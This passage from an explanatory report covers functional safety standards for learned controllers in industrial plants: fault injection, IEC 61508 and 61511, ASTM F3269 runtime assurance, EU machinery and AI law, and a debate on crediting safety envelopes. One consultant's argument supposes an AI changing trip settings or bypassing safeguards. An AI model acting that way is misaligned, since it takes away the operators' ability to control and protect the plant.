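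The report suggests using fault injection to imitate faults in the computer hardware, by changing individual weights (the trained numbers inside a neural network). This is a narrower purpose than testing an envelope, for which the report's general advice on testing is more useful. It recommends running the same scenarios in pure simulation and on real control hardware, checking the simulator before relying on it, and repeating the final on-site test of a safety stop enough times for a statistical analysis. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the 2022 draft, gives hardware delays in feedback loops as an example of something that is hard to simulate and needs physical tests.

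A successor, technical specification TS 22440, will turn some of this guidance into requirements. The German standards body DIN's entry for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The specification is not finished, and comments on the draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026.

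The delay also affects IEC 61508. The British standards body BSI has published the draft scope of the third edition, which covers class I algorithms, and class II only in combination with TS 22440. If the third edition appears before TS 22440, it will refer engineers to an unfinished document for most machine learning. The draft does not cover class III software, though its safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it.

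### The aviation practice

Aviation has a dedicated standard for runtime assurance, ASTM International's F3269. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. The standard applies to complex functions, including learned ones, that engineers cannot fully assure by conventional means.

The practice concentrates the assurance work on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function (the fallback), so the complex function can remain untrusted. A process plant can usually rely on a separate shutdown, such as shutting off the feed, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so its protection has to keep controlling it. Runtime assurance is therefore a central part of the safety argument for aircraft.

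ASTM F3269 is still a poor precedent for giving credit to an envelope that is ordinary control software, because the credit in the aviation design comes from components built to a higher standard than the function they guard. A plant could copy this by moving its monitor and fallback to separate, well-assured hardware, as NASA did on the F-15. That would also bring the design much closer to meeting IEC 61511.

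### European law

Two European Union laws apply to learned safety components. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, sets safety requirements for machines. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed how the two laws interact and postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

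| Learned system | Main requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a machine | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to be added | 20 January 2027, and by 2 August 2028 for the additions |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

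Before the change, a manufacturer of a machine with a high-risk learned component would have had to meet the technical requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes, and that harmonised standards on AI in machinery are not yet available. Until they are, manufacturers can use relevant standards recognised under the AI Act.

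The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It also requires that faults in a control system's hardware or software do not create a hazard, and that changes made during learning do not push the machine beyond safe limits.

The 2026 amendment rewrote the definition that determines whether a learned controller counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the amendment's explanatory text, systems intended solely for automation or optimising performance do not serve such a purpose. This seems to exclude a controller installed to save steam. But the definition also includes any component "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people. A controller that could overfill a vessel of acid might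 qualify this way, and a manufacturer would need to show that other protection prevents the danger.

The envelope's purpose is to prevent harm, but the AI Act does not treat software that only follows handwritten rules as AI. A conventional projection or monitor therefore falls outside the Act's high-risk requirements, while a trained monitor with the same job could be subject to them. This gives engineers another reason to keep the envelope simple.

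Neither law explicitly requires fault injection. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. It also requires resilience to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. Fault injection is an obvious way to produce evidence that a system meets these requirements, but a manufacturer could try to satisfy an assessor with analysis or ordinary tests.

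Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A supplier could therefore keep selling an unchanged controller after August 2028 without producing this evidence, unless the controller is intended for use by a public authority.

### The dispute over credit

Some engineers want the safety case to rest entirely on independent conventional protection. Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that an autonomous system should never be "both optimizer and protector". Koelemij assumes that any operator, sensor or program can eventually be wrong, and concludes that protection should be deterministic, separately validated and outside the AI's control,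 so that the AI cannot change a trip setting or bypass a safeguard.

*AI at work* (2021) notes that a 2020 ISO/IEC overview of trustworthy AI already offered only conventional safety functions, such as light barriers, for safety-critical uses. Koelemij warns that an attacker could move setpoints in small, individually plausible steps until the plant has little margin left. An envelope that relies on the same data may accept every step.

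Other engineers would count a well-tested envelope as part of the protection. Hess and colleagues, for example, include a safety filter in the risk calculation. If the envelope is left out of the calculation, the plant may pay for a SIL 3 shutdown system when SIL 2 would be enough, and the operator has less reason to spend money on testing the envelope.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A handwritten monitor is as deterministic as a conventional trip, so Koelemij's objection to opaque, adaptive software does not apply to it. The objection to shared equipment still applies, and more testing cannot resolve it.

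The case for giving an envelope no credit for risk reduction is therefore strong when it shares its gauge and valve with the learned controller. The case is weaker when the envelope has separate equipment and fixed software, since IEC 61511 then allows a risk reduction factor of 10. A fault-injection campaign could help support a claim to that factor by showing that the separation works. Claiming more than 10 on test results alone would require a change to the standard, and the differences between injected and real faults are a good reason for caution.

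Operators can also measure the envelope's benefit without counting it as a protection layer. IEC 61511 requires them to compare how often the safety system acts with the rate they assumed in the design. If they assumed once a year and the system acts only twice in ten years, the envelope may be helping, though so few events leave wide uncertainty. If the system acts three times in the first year, the operator has to revisit the safety case, however well the envelope performed in its tests.
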